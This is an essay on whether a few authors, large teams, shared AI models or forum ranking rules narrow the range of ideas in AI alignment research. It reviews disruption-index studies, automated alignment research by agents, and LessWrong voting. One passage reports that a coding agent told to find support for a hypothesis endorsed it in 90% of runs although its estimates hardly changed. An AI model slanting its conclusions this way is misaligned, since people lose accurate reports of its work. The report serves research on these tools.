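The closest comparison to alignment is research on global catastrophic risk, which studies disasters that could kill a large share of humanity, including ones advanced AI might cause. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) found 3,437 documents that mentioned global catastrophic or existential risk. They used software to group documents that cited the same sources, then set aside groups on other subjects. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters, on subjects such as AI,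 climate change, pandemics and governance.

A few people wrote much of this literature. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger wrote the most documents, and many of the other prolific authors worked on food security. In two of the ten clusters, one on the field's basic concepts and one on food security and global resilience, a small group produced most of the work.

The field's subjects nevertheless became more varied. Between 2000 and 2010, the field published about ten documents a year or fewer, mostly on basic concepts and governance. By 2023, it was publishing more than 150 a year, spread more evenly over the clusters. The food security cluster appeared in 2015. Its authors drew on the early conceptual work to develop a more specific subject of their own. This cluster is one of the clearest additions to the field's range, even though its output is among the most concentrated.

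Jehn and colleagues also found that the most prolific authors were generally not the most influential. Based on citations and similar measures, they named Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Milan Ćirković as the most influential researchers, and only Ćirković was also among the most prolific. Bostrom and Ord drew attention to the field mainly through a few widely read papers and books. Counting publications alone would therefore miss two of the people most likely to have shaped what others studied.

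This shows that a field with prolific authors can widen, but not that those authors widened it. The number of documents grew more than fifteenfold, and a larger literature tends to cover more subjects whoever writes it. Events also changed what people studied. In 2020, the number of new documents on pandemics rose while output in the other clusters fell or stayed flat, presumably because of COVID-19.

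Because the method groups documents by shared sources, it also readily treats a small, close-knit team as a separate cluster if its members keep citing the same papers. The food security cluster may therefore look more distinct than its ideas are, although feeding people after a disaster is clearly a different subject from defining existential risk. Jehn works at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, one of the field's most prolific organisations, and Jehn's team used its own judgment to decide which clusters to keep.

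Despite this variety, nuclear war did not form its own cluster, although researchers have studied it for about as long as climate change. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom wrote about 60% of the publications. Jehn and colleagues note that a few organisations in those countries dominate the field, which makes it hard for people elsewhere to enter. A field can therefore add subjects while still excluding people who might have suggested others.

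### Widening and narrowing in alignment research

The studies of scientists' deaths make it likely that leading scientists keep some outsiders away from their own subjects. Neither those studies nor the studies of citations show that leading scientists reduce the number of subjects a whole field pursues. The history of catastrophic risk research is weak evidence that a small group can increase that number.

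How well these findings apply to alignment depends partly on who counts as dominant. The physics definition, the top 0.1%, can't be used because it would cover less than one person in a field of about 600 technical researchers. The top 5%, roughly the share of life scientists who counted as stars, would be 30 people. They could easily include the leaders of most research agendas, and would then be a varied group who disagree with one another.

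Deterrence also requires outsiders who would otherwise enter the field. The life scientists' subfields were no larger than many alignment agendas, but American medical schools alone employed more than 200,000 people who might have moved into them. Interpretability can similarly draw on machine learning, where many researchers already have the necessary skills. A famous laboratory could plausibly discourage some of them, especially if they expect it to publish first because it has better access to models. Agent foundations has no comparable pool of potential entrants, so a dominant author's departure would be more likely to end a small agenda than to make room for newcomers.

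Gatekeeping could be more direct in alignment than it was in biomedicine, where hardly any of the star scientists sat on funding panels. In alignment, the same senior researcher may set an agenda, train newcomers in it and help decide who later gets funding. Nobody has published a count of how many leading authors hold these positions, so this concern remains untested.

Such control can also be useful. Azoulay and colleagues point out that in a new field, shared assumptions and methods may help people build on one another's work, and that the prospect of leading a subject may encourage scientists to take risks. Alignment is young enough for both arguments to apply. They are weaker if the shared assumptions are wrong, because researchers would take longer to notice the error without competing assumptions.

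The number of papers an author writes does little to show whether they widen or narrow the field. What other people do afterwards would be more informative. If researchers with no tie to the author take up a new problem the author introduced and attack it with different methods, the author has probably added to the field's range. Authors who link separate communities, like the well-connected ones in Roytburg and Miller's network, may do so as well. If gatekeeping occurs, proposals that ignore or contradict a leading author's approach will fail more often than equally good proposals that follow it. To detect imitation, researchers would need to show that newcomers' work becomes more like the leader's over time, and does so more than the work of newcomers who joined the same agenda under someone else.

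Leading alignment researchers sometimes change subject, stop publishing or join companies that keep their work private. A researcher could study these departures in the same way as the stars' deaths, by recording who then enters the subject and what they cite. But the departures are not random, since people may leave when an idea has stopped producing results, and there are few of them. With 452 deaths, the estimated 9% rise in non-collaborators' papers had a margin of error of about six percentage points. With a dozen departures and similarly variable data, the margin would be about 35 points, too wide to detect an effect of that size. Interviewing people who entered the subject, and people who considered it but decided against it, would probably reveal more.

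## What team size shows about new ideas

Leading researchers often run large teams, in which junior members work on a problem someone else chose. If large teams produce fewer new ideas than small ones, a field that gathers its people into a few big projects might narrow its range of ideas. Most research on whether they do relies on one citation score, the disruption index. Critics have questioned that score, which casts doubt on the main findings.

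### How the disruption index works

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the index in 2017. They reasoned that when a paper replaces earlier work, later authors cite the paper and stop citing its sources. When it extends earlier work, they cite both. The formula is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the study but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the study and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the study. The score runs from −1 for work that only develops earlier ideas to 1 for work that only displaces them.

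Suppose ten later papers cite a study. Seven of them cite none of its references, and the other three also cite one of its references. Another ten papers cite the references but not the study. The first row of the table gives the result for this example, and each of the other two rows changes one detail.

| Case | F | B | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 7 | 3 | 10 | 0.20 |
| The references are more popular | 7 | 3 | 90 | 0.04 |
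| The study lists one more reference, which two of the seven also cite | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The study's content is the same in every row. Its score falls because other people cite its sources more often or because its reference list is longer.

A high score also doesn't mean that the field's range of ideas has grown. A method that makes four rivals obsolete is highly disruptive, but it leaves the field with fewer approaches.

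### Why small teams looked more disruptive

In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) applied the index to journal articles, American patents and software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For software, they counted copying another project's code as a citation. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2019, covers more than 65 million works from 1954 to 2014.

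Disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Its percentile rank dropped by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software between teams of one and teams of fifty. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but their papers were 72% more likely to be in the top 5% by disruption. Small teams built on older and less popular work, and their papers took longer to attract citations. Large teams built on recent successes, including those of small teams. Wu and colleagues concluded that small teams open up new problems, that large teams develop them, and that science needs both.

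The pattern could arise because different people or kinds of research need different team sizes. Wu and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same author, for almost 89,000 researchers, and about two-thirds of the effect remained. Papers by the same author can still differ in more than team size. For example, a physicist may write a speculative essay alone and run an experiment with thirty colleagues. Controlling for broad topic made little difference, but the researchers acknowledged they could have missed finer differences between projects.

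The effect is also small in absolute terms. For the same author, each additional team member lowered the index by 0.00018, so ten more people would lower it by about 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. Percentile ranks make this look much larger because most papers score close to zero. The main exceptions were engineering and computing, where researchers publish mostly at conferences and the data covered only journals. Much alignment research appears at such conferences.

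### The dispute over declining disruption

Park, Leahey and Funk (2021) used the same index in *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, published in *Nature* in 2023, to measure how disruptive papers were five years after publication. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers hardly changed, so they became a smaller share of a growing literature.

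Park and colleagues linked the decline to a narrower use of earlier work. Authors cited less varied sources, cited themselves more, and gave a larger share of their citations to the most-cited 1% of papers. The evidence is only a correlation, but if these habits reduce disruption, how narrowly researchers cite may matter more than how much a few authors publish.

One criticism is that missing references distort the scores. If a database records no references for a paper, B and R must both be zero, so a single citation gives the paper a score of 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) found 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 in the original data. A software bug had hidden them from a chart, but they still counted towards the averages. Without them, the decline in the average score for papers almost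 vanished. Holst and colleagues also checked 100 papers that a second database listed as having no references, and found that 93 did have some.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* and blamed the second database. Of the 100 papers, 48 were also in the database they had used. That database had the references for 45 of them and had led them to exclude the other three. About a fifth of the critics' sample was not research, including 456 *For Dummies* guides. When Park and colleagues removed every paper without references from the critics' data, average disruption still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

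*Nature* published both sides in August 2026. By then, the critics had changed their paper's title to say that data errors "can partially drive" the decline. But in an announcement from VUB, the Brussels university where most of them work, their leader, Vincent Ginis, said that correcting the errors removes almost all of it. Missing references probably exaggerated the decline, but whether they account for most of it depends on which records and statistical model researchers use.

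Longer reference lists cause a separate problem, as the table's last row illustrates. The average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, simulated a growing literature and found that average disruption declined while reference lists lengthened, then rose once the lists stopped growing. They also compared two article formats in *PNAS*. Articles in the longer format had 39% more references and disruption scores slightly closer to zero, and the extra references explained the whole difference in scores.

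In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) list 105 studies, most of which also report a decline. The team includes the three researchers who wrote the original paper, and many of the studies use versions of the same index, so they may share its faults. A few don't use citations and instead compare the features of cars or the sound of recorded music. AI is a partial exception, since one study found that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, while another found that AI patents became less disruptive.

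Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the index entirely, arguing in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that it tracks citing habits. A paper scores 0.33 if two later papers cite it without its sources and a third cites it with them, but that doesn't make it a breakthrough. In another team's data, 57.5% of Iraqi papers and 56% of Nigerian papers had positive scores, compared with 26.9% of Chinese papers. This may be because researchers in small scientific systems cite local work instead of the usual international sources.

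### Whether the team-size result survives

Larger teams write longer reference lists, so the same flaw could have produced the team-size result. When Petersen and colleagues controlled for references and citations in 7.8 million articles, differences between team sizes were less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The relationship turned positive at eight co-authors.

Lingfei Wu, who had led the original team-size study, replied with two co-authors in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) that five years of citations are too few, because small teams' papers take longer to attract notice. Using the same statistical model, they reproduced the positive effect of team size on the disruption index at five years, but found a negative effect once papers had ten years or more to collect citations.

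Huang and Xie (October 2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, tried to remove the influence of reference lists altogether. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors, then recalculated the disruption index. It now rose with team size, whether papers had two years to collect citations or thirty. This is evidence against the explanation that small teams only need more time.

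However, the deletions may favour large teams. If a team's paper has forty references and loses thirty at random, it will probably lose the one or two works it builds on most directly, and later papers that cite those works will no longer count against it. A solo paper with ten references keeps all ten. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which earlier works remain, and they don't claim that larger teams cause more disruption.

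They also proposed a new index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. The average rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index was much better at identifying recognised breakthroughs, such as the work behind Nobel Prizes. Given a randomly chosen recognised paper and a randomly chosen ordinary one, it ranks the recognised paper higher 94 to 98% of the time, depending on the award, compared with 26 to 79% for the old index.

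*Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) argues that the new index is also flawed, because it favors highly cited papers. Suppose 100 papers cite a study, and only ten cite one of its references. Even if all ten also cite the study, its score against that reference is (90 − 10) / 100 = 0.8. A highly cited paper therefore scores well against its obscure references even if it closely follows a famous one. For example, a Nobel-winning experiment that extended another group's discovery of a new state of matter from rubidium to sodium scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one. Papers by larger teams receive more citations on average, so their scores on the new index may partly reflect citations instead of disruption.

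Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equal numbers of references, which avoids deleting references at random. Among papers with 20, 30 or 40 references, those by several authors were more likely than solo papers to be in the bottom 5% of the original index, and the gap was widest for teams of ten or more. This is fairly good evidence that large teams more often write papers that strongly develop earlier work. It doesn't show that they write fewer disruptive ones, because the comparison covers only the bottom of the scale. Whether small teams are more disruptive on average remains unsettled.

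Studying the topics of papers provides a check that doesn't use the index. In *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) sampled about 48,000 articles from six fields. Between 2010 and 2022, teams grew by an estimated 37%, while the topics within each paper became slightly more alike. When the researchers adjusted recent papers to the earlier mix of team sizes, the narrowing shrank by over a third in engineering and over a quarter in medicine, but some remained in all six fields, so larger teams can explain only part of it. Narrower papers can still add up to a broader field if each covers something different.

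### Team size and concentration

None of these studies measures output concentration, which can be low in a field with large teams and high in a field with no teams. If 100 people form ten teams of ten and each team writes one paper, everyone has the same output. If ten of 100 solo authors write ten papers each and the other 90 write one each, the top ten write 53% of the papers.

Large teams can make senior people look more prolific. A researcher who writes two papers a year, each with one colleague, has a whole count of two and a fractional count of one. If that researcher joins ten papers with ten authors each, the whole count rises to ten but the fractional count stays at one. A rise in whole counts could therefore make it look as if a few leaders are taking over a field when teams have only become larger.

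The senior researcher's influence on ideas may still have grown, depending on how similar the ten projects are and who chose them. Neither count includes that information, so anyone studying a senior author's effect should record each paper's agenda and, if possible, who proposed it.

### Company papers, fellowships and forum posts

The average paper in Roytburg and Miller's conference data had at least 3.9 authors, based on their counts of people with one paper and with several. But that average covers very different kinds of work. A company paper may list dozens of people because many of them built the model or ran the computers, even if only two or three had the idea, so its author list can be a poor guide to how many people shaped the research.

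Employers may matter more than team size. A study of 143,000 AI researchers, listed in the inventory of disruption studies, found that those who moved from universities to companies later produced less disruptive work. The cause could be company priorities, or researchers may tend to move when their work is ready for development.

Fellowship teams are usually small and mostly newcomers. In *Beginner's Charm* (2025), teams with a higher share of beginners had higher disruption scores at every team size and in all 19 disciplines. This is weak evidence that fellowships produce new directions, because the study uses the disputed disruption index and a mentor often chooses the fellow's topic. A fellow may take a fresh approach to the mentor's problem without adding a new agenda.

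Solo forum posts would probably score highest on the index, regardless of how new their ideas are. Many have no formal references, so a single citation could give them the maximum score, as it does for the faulty records that Holst and colleagues found. Alignment is also too young for the test. If papers need ten years to collect citations, there will be little to analyse before the 2030s, because the main conferences still accepted hardly any safety papers in 2019.

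A fairer test would compare work on the same agenda, from the same year and kind of venue, by people with similar experience and access to models. Where possible, it would follow the same researchers as they moved between small and large teams. Readers who didn't know the authors' names could judge whether each piece introduced a new problem or method, and a later check could show whether people outside the team had adopted it. Team size should mean the number of people who shaped the research, which the authors would have to report.

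The test should also compare equal amounts of effort. A funder can support ten researchers as one team or as five pairs, and the five pairs will usually try more ideas. Even if the large team's paper is more likely to open a new line of work than any one pair's paper, the five pairs together may open more. But some experiments need all ten people. The comparison should count new lines of work per year of researcher time, include failed projects, and treat experiments that only a large team could run as a separate group.

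## When a few AI models produce much of the research

Researchers now use language models to suggest ideas, run experiments and draft papers. If many of them rely on the same few models, the range of ideas in a field could shrink even when its papers are spread evenly across hundreds of authors.

Suppose that 100 authors write one paper each, five on each of 20 agendas. The effective number of agendas is 20. Now suppose that 60 authors, three from each agenda, ask a model what to work on and take its first suggestion. They use three models, with 20 authors using each. Each model suggests a single agenda to all its users, and the three agendas are different. The other 40 authors keep their agendas. Three agendas now have 22 papers each and the other 17 have two each. The effective number has fallen to 6.6, but every author still has one paper, so the Gini coefficient is still zero.

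Lepori, Andersen and Donnay (2025), in *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics*, suggest that AI-generated text may change what we measure when we count authors, words and references. Author counts could mislead most in fields with many newcomers, such as computer science, because readers may take many new names as a sign of many new ideas.

### Papers that use AI

The largest study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the papers that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics. Hao and colleagues measured this range by how wide a region the papers' embeddings covered.

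The 4.63% is a gap in range between AI-assisted papers and other papers, not a fall in the range of science as a whole. Papers that share any tool will probably cover a narrower range of subjects than papers that don't, because each tool suits some subjects better than others. Hao and colleagues found that AI-assisted work moves towards areas with the most data, where machine learning is most useful. Science as a whole would have narrowed only if researchers had given up other subjects to write these papers.

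Selection also affects the threefold gap in output. Scientists with more money, larger teams or better data may be quicker to adopt AI, and they would probably have published more without it. The study spans several eras of AI, so many of its papers will have used machine learning to analyse data rather than a language model to choose a question. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about what happens when models supply the ideas.

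Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) found a more favourable result in over a million papers from 2004 to 2024, reported in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* They counted a paper as creative if it was both novel and well cited. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth, depending on the measure. Papers that applied existing AI models did best at combining earlier knowledge in new ways, while those that adapted a model to a particular problem did relatively better at introducing new concepts.

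Both studies can be right, because a thousand papers can each be novel and still cover the same few areas. Ding and colleagues' result has the same selection problem, since able scientists may be more likely to use AI. They also cite a study of American biomedical funding, which found that AI-assisted proposals were less distinctive but more likely to win grants. If that pattern holds elsewhere, funders could magnify a small loss of variety among applicants.

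### Ideas from research agents

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, studied research agents' ideas directly. A research agent is a language model set up to carry out several steps of research by itself, such as searching the literature, proposing an idea and criticising it. Tang and Yang combined five set-ups with five models and gave each agent five related papers to start from. The prompts asked for novel ideas, and all but the simplest set-up could search for more papers. The agents produced 219,655 usable ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power.

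| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The first row measures variety most directly, and the AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than the human papers. The gap appeared in all twelve fields except mathematics. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, so using several models closed less than half of the gap.

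The other rows are weaker evidence of narrowing. For these, Tang and Yang compared the ideas with later papers that cited at least one of the five starting papers. A paper can cite another in passing and be about something else, so some of the extra distance in the second row would appear however adventurous the agents' ideas were. Ideas score well in the third row if they match whatever became popular, so a truly unusual idea would score badly. The AI citation score is an estimate from the 20 most similar human papers, a method that predicts a real paper's citations only weakly. Even the first row may partly reflect style, because ideas that one model writes in one format tend to have similar wording.

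About 90% of the agents' ideas introduced a method that the starting papers lacked, but only 10.5% introduced a new research question. Agents that behave this way could add many papers to an agenda without starting a new one.

The models were GPT-5.4 and four open-weight models with 8 to 35 billion parameters. All five are far behind the best models of December 2026, some of which have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Newer models may therefore have better ideas, but not necessarily more varied ones. GPT-5.4 was the strongest model in the study and had the narrowest range, at 0.518 compared with 0.585 for human papers. It was also the only model whose estimated citation score matched that of the human papers. If everyone in a field used it, the field might produce better papers on fewer subjects.

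### Automated alignment research

Anthropic has published several studies in which agents do alignment research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that, with little human help, reduces failures such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, April 2026) announces a study that also measured how varied the agents' ideas were.

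For that study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The problem resembles the one people face when supervising an AI system more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, it made no measurable difference.

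Wen and colleagues had a model sort the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods, then used entropy to track how evenly the ideas were spread across them. Agents that chose their own directions soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Agents that each started with a different, loosely worded direction stayed more spread out, improved faster and finished with a higher score. The comparison was between two teams of nine, so luck could explain some of the difference in scores.

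*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. (A later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops "reliably" from the title.) For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small model, tested them on public benchmarks and shared the results. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people had worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours.

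The contest favored the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the people could not. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy attempts for each failure. The result still shows that agents can quickly find good methods when a benchmark defines success.

For each failure, the agents converged on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a method that builds on a well-known 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% were to train the model to prefer one answer over another. Chen and colleagues call each failure "a method monoculture" and attribute the convergence to the dominant literature. If they are right, well-known human authors can steer a field through the models, even when the people using the models have never read those authors' work.

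How narrow the agents look again depends on the categories. When Chen and colleagues sorted the proposals into seven to ten finer families for each failure, entropy averaged about half of its maximum, as if the proposals were spread evenly across roughly three families. Entropy fell slightly during the runs while scores kept rising. They found no correlation between the variety of the agents' ideas and the agents' success, and giving five agents different human ideas to start from didn't help.

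That last result seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding. This may be because their directions were vague, while Chen and colleagues gave each agent a specific proposal. In Wen and colleagues' early trials, specific ideas that a model had generated in advance also worked much worse than vague directions.

Neither study shows that agents' ideas are less varied than people's. Chen and colleagues did not measure the variety of the 30 human ideas. For deception, the best human idea and the best AI method relied on the same mechanism. When a model rated novelty from 0 to 100, the agents' winning methods for sycophancy and power seeking scored 39 and 42, slightly higher than the human ideas, which scored 36 and 41. Convergence may do little harm when everyone is trying to raise the same score. It matters more when nobody knows how to measure success, as in much of agent foundations.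 These studies did not cover such problems.

### Judging proposals

Models could also narrow a field by helping people choose which ideas to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. For the 92 pairs in the test, it estimates that other researchers would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% at maximum reasoning effort but only 48% at low effort. Most of the other models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

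The ten researchers in Baig and colleagues' study often disagreed too, and before discussing the proposals they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The 77% applies only to pairs of proposals that one researcher was confident about after a discussion and had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A commenter on *TASTE*'s LessWrong page calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

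The study suggests that research could become less varied if funders and mentors all consulted the same model. When people disagree as much as these researchers did, different funders and mentors will back different proposals, and more kinds of work survive. If they all relied on one model, they would tend to reject the same proposals, and its biases would affect all their decisions. The models in the test gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, and changing the order of two proposals moved some models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points. The study can't show whether models favour familiar ideas over unusual human ones, because it did not measure variety and one model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote all of the proposals.

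### When agents stay varied

In at least one case, AI agents have matched the variety of human researchers' methods. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent worked on the question 20 times with no memory of earlier attempts. Codex, running GPT-5.5, varied its methods about as much as the human teams did. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. No statistical model from either agent exactly matched one from a human team.

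These agents had no benchmark score to raise and could not see one another's results, which may explain why they didn't converge as Chen and colleagues' agents did. They also all worked on the same question, so the variety in their methods is consistent with Tang and Yang's finding that agents vary methods more than questions. Despite this variety, instructions could still sway the agents' conclusions. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that endorsed it rose from 10% to 90%, even though the estimates hardly changed.

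People can also make agents search more widely. Chen and colleagues ran two extra agents that could test a method only if a model rated it novel enough. The novelty of the winning methods rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, and their benchmark scores were at least as good as before. In a separate test with simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

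*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation to study when shared advice harms a community. Each of 100 simulated researchers has a strategy of 20 yes-or-no decisions, and the value of each decision depends on several of the others. In each round, a researcher may copy a more successful neighbour, change one decision within their own expertise, or ask an AI system about the ten decisions it can advise on. Researchers adopt a change only if it improves their results.

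In the basic version, the AI system recommended the current best performer's settings to everyone. This reduced the variety of strategies by an average of 25% over the period before the community settled on one. Communities still benefited if the AI system's ten decisions had little to do with the other ten, if researchers asked it only some of the time, and if they had limited expertise. Otherwise the advice did little good or left communities worse off. The most expert communities often gained at first and then fell behind, because everyone had settled too early on a moderately good strategy.

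Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two remedies. Drawing each recommendation at random from the top tenth of performers helped only when the two sets of decisions were largely separate. Telling each researcher which single change would most improve their own strategy helped under a much wider range of conditions, and at low rates of use it preserved variety or slightly increased it. This second remedy assumes an AI system that has detailed information about each researcher's situation and can predict which change will work. Results were only slightly worse when the system sometimes made mistakes, but real advice on alignment is much harder to check. The simulation shows how shared advice could narrow a field, but it doesn't measure how much this has happened.

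### A check for the field

Training programmes could directly test how AI affects applicants' ideas. A programme would randomly assign 200 willing applicants to two groups and ask each applicant for a one-page research proposal. One group would write down an idea before using any model, and the other would start by asking a model for suggestions. Random assignment avoids the selection problem in the studies by Hao and Ding because it would split the people who like using AI between the groups.

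The organisers would rewrite all the proposals in a common format, so that a model's style didn't make its ideas look alike. Readers who didn't know which group a proposal came from would assign it to an agenda from a fixed list and record whether its question was new or only its method. The organisers could then compare the groups by the effective number of agendas and the average distance between proposals. Both groups have 100 proposals, so neither would look more varied because of its size.

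Researchers could also track changes from year to year without relying on authors to disclose AI use. For a fixed set of open problems, they would ask each leading model for 50 proposals and list the most common ideas. Readers would then count how many of that year's human proposals matched the list, and do the same for proposals from before 2022. With 200 proposals from each period, they could be fairly confident of detecting a rise in matches from 30% to 45%. Such a rise would not prove that models were the cause, because models also learn from recently published research. Repeating the count with an older model, trained before the recent proposals existed, would rule out that explanation.

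## How forums can give more authors a hearing

On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, votes, a ranking formula and a few moderators largely determine which posts people see. A post with an unusual idea can therefore drop out of view within hours, even if nobody meant to discourage it.

### How posts reach readers

LessWrong gives experienced users heavier votes. According to a table by jimrandomh and others, a normal vote is worth 1 point from a new account and 2 points from anyone with at least 1,000 karma, a maximum set in February 2020. A strong vote, cast by holding the button down, is worth 2 points at 10 karma, 6 at 1,000, 10 at 25,000 and 16 at 500,000. The highest karma total in May 2026 was 161,838, which gives a strong vote of 13 points.

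Since its relaunch as LessWrong 2.0, the site has ranked recent posts by a formula borrowed from the technology site Hacker News:

score = karma / (age + b)ᵃ

A post rises as it gains karma and sinks as it ages. *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* gives the formula but not the values of its constants, a and b. The example below uses the values in the Hacker News code that n2n3 (2010) posted online, where a is 1.8 and b is two hours. LessWrong's values may differ.

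Suppose two equally good posts go up at the same moment, one by a known author and one by an unknown author. Ten of the known author's followers immediately vote for the first post. Eight have between 1,000 and 25,000 karma and cast normal votes, and two have 25,000 and cast strong votes, for a total of 36 points. The unknown author's post gets four normal votes from new accounts, for a total of 4 points. Each post then gains 4 points an hour until its score falls below 1 and it drops off the front page. The hourly rate and the cutoff are invented.

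| Post | Karma at the start | Hours on the front page | Karma when it drops off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown author | 4 | 1.9 | 12 |
| Known author, if every early vote counted 1 point | 10 | 4.2 | 27 |
| Known author, with weighted votes | 36 | 8.6 | 71 |

The known author's lead grows from 32 points to 59, although readers on the front page liked the posts equally. If each early vote counted for one point, the final lead would be 15, so most of the lead comes from the vote weights. Other constants would change how many hours each post stays on the front page, but the post that starts ahead would still stay there longer.

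The formula now fills only half of the default list for logged-in users, and a recommendation engine chooses the other half. LessWrong's *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* announced the change in 2024. In early tests, people who saw the engine's choices clicked 20 to 30% more often than a control group, but mainly on posts with provocative titles. The developers then required half of the recommendations to be more than a year old and only a fifth to be less than 30 days old. This lowered the click rate, which they accepted. The change gives older posts another chance to be read, but the engine learns from what people click, read and vote on, so it has little data on a post that nobody opened.

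LessWrong also boosts posts on rationality and on how the world works, a rule it introduced when AI posts seemed about to crowd out everything else. An alignment post therefore starts out ranked slightly lower than posts on those topics, whoever wrote it. Moderators can promote any post by curating it, and they curate about three a week. The site emails curated posts to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025.

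### Who can post

The Alignment Forum is harder to enter. Its *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* gives the rules as of August 2021. About 50 to 100 members can post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough to join, because the forum usually invites people only after several members are excited about their work. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a person who had approved applications said people usually got in by writing good comments on LessWrong, attending certain events, or having a name the approver recognised from good alignment work. The last route favours people who are already known.

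Before the 2021 rules, an author could be unable to join a discussion of their own work on the AI Alignment Forum. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* describes how its author, who had co-written a long survey of interpretability papers, applied for membership twice and could not answer comments on the survey. Authors can now reply on any post of theirs that a member promotes. Non-members can also submit work directly, and the forum promises to decide within three days and to explain any rejection in at least a sentence. The post appears on LessWrong in the meantime.

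LessWrong's moderators check every new user's first post and first comment, and the site then limits newcomers to three comments a day and one post a week until they earn karma. In *LW moderation* (2023), written when moderators feared a surge of poor submissions, one of them concluded that the right standard depends on how many new people arrive. The site has since published the submissions it rejects so that newcomers can see what the standard is.

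AI-written text has made moderators stricter. LessWrong introduced a policy by March 2026 that requires authors to put text that a language model wrote or substantially revised in a labelled block. Software rejects posts, including those by established users, if text outside these blocks looks AI-written. Light editing and research help from a model need no label. LessWrong has since added that first-time users should use almost no AI text. People who aren't fluent in English may write in their own language and have a model translate word for word, which keeps the site open to some authors it would otherwise lose.

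The policy is easier on people the moderators know. When one established researcher objected that it seemed to cover several of his popular posts, moderators reviewed them and said they were fine. They also offered to let authors skip the label if they asked before publishing. A newcomer with the same writing habits would probably be rejected. The EA Forum is more lenient. In July 2026, it began labelling posts automatically based on a detector's score (EA Forum, 2026).

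Filters can also help genuine newcomers. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader wanted to give new users a chance but found that most long, complicated posts by unknown accounts were AI-generated. Readers who have wasted enough time on such posts will stop opening posts by authors they don't know.

### A second look after a year

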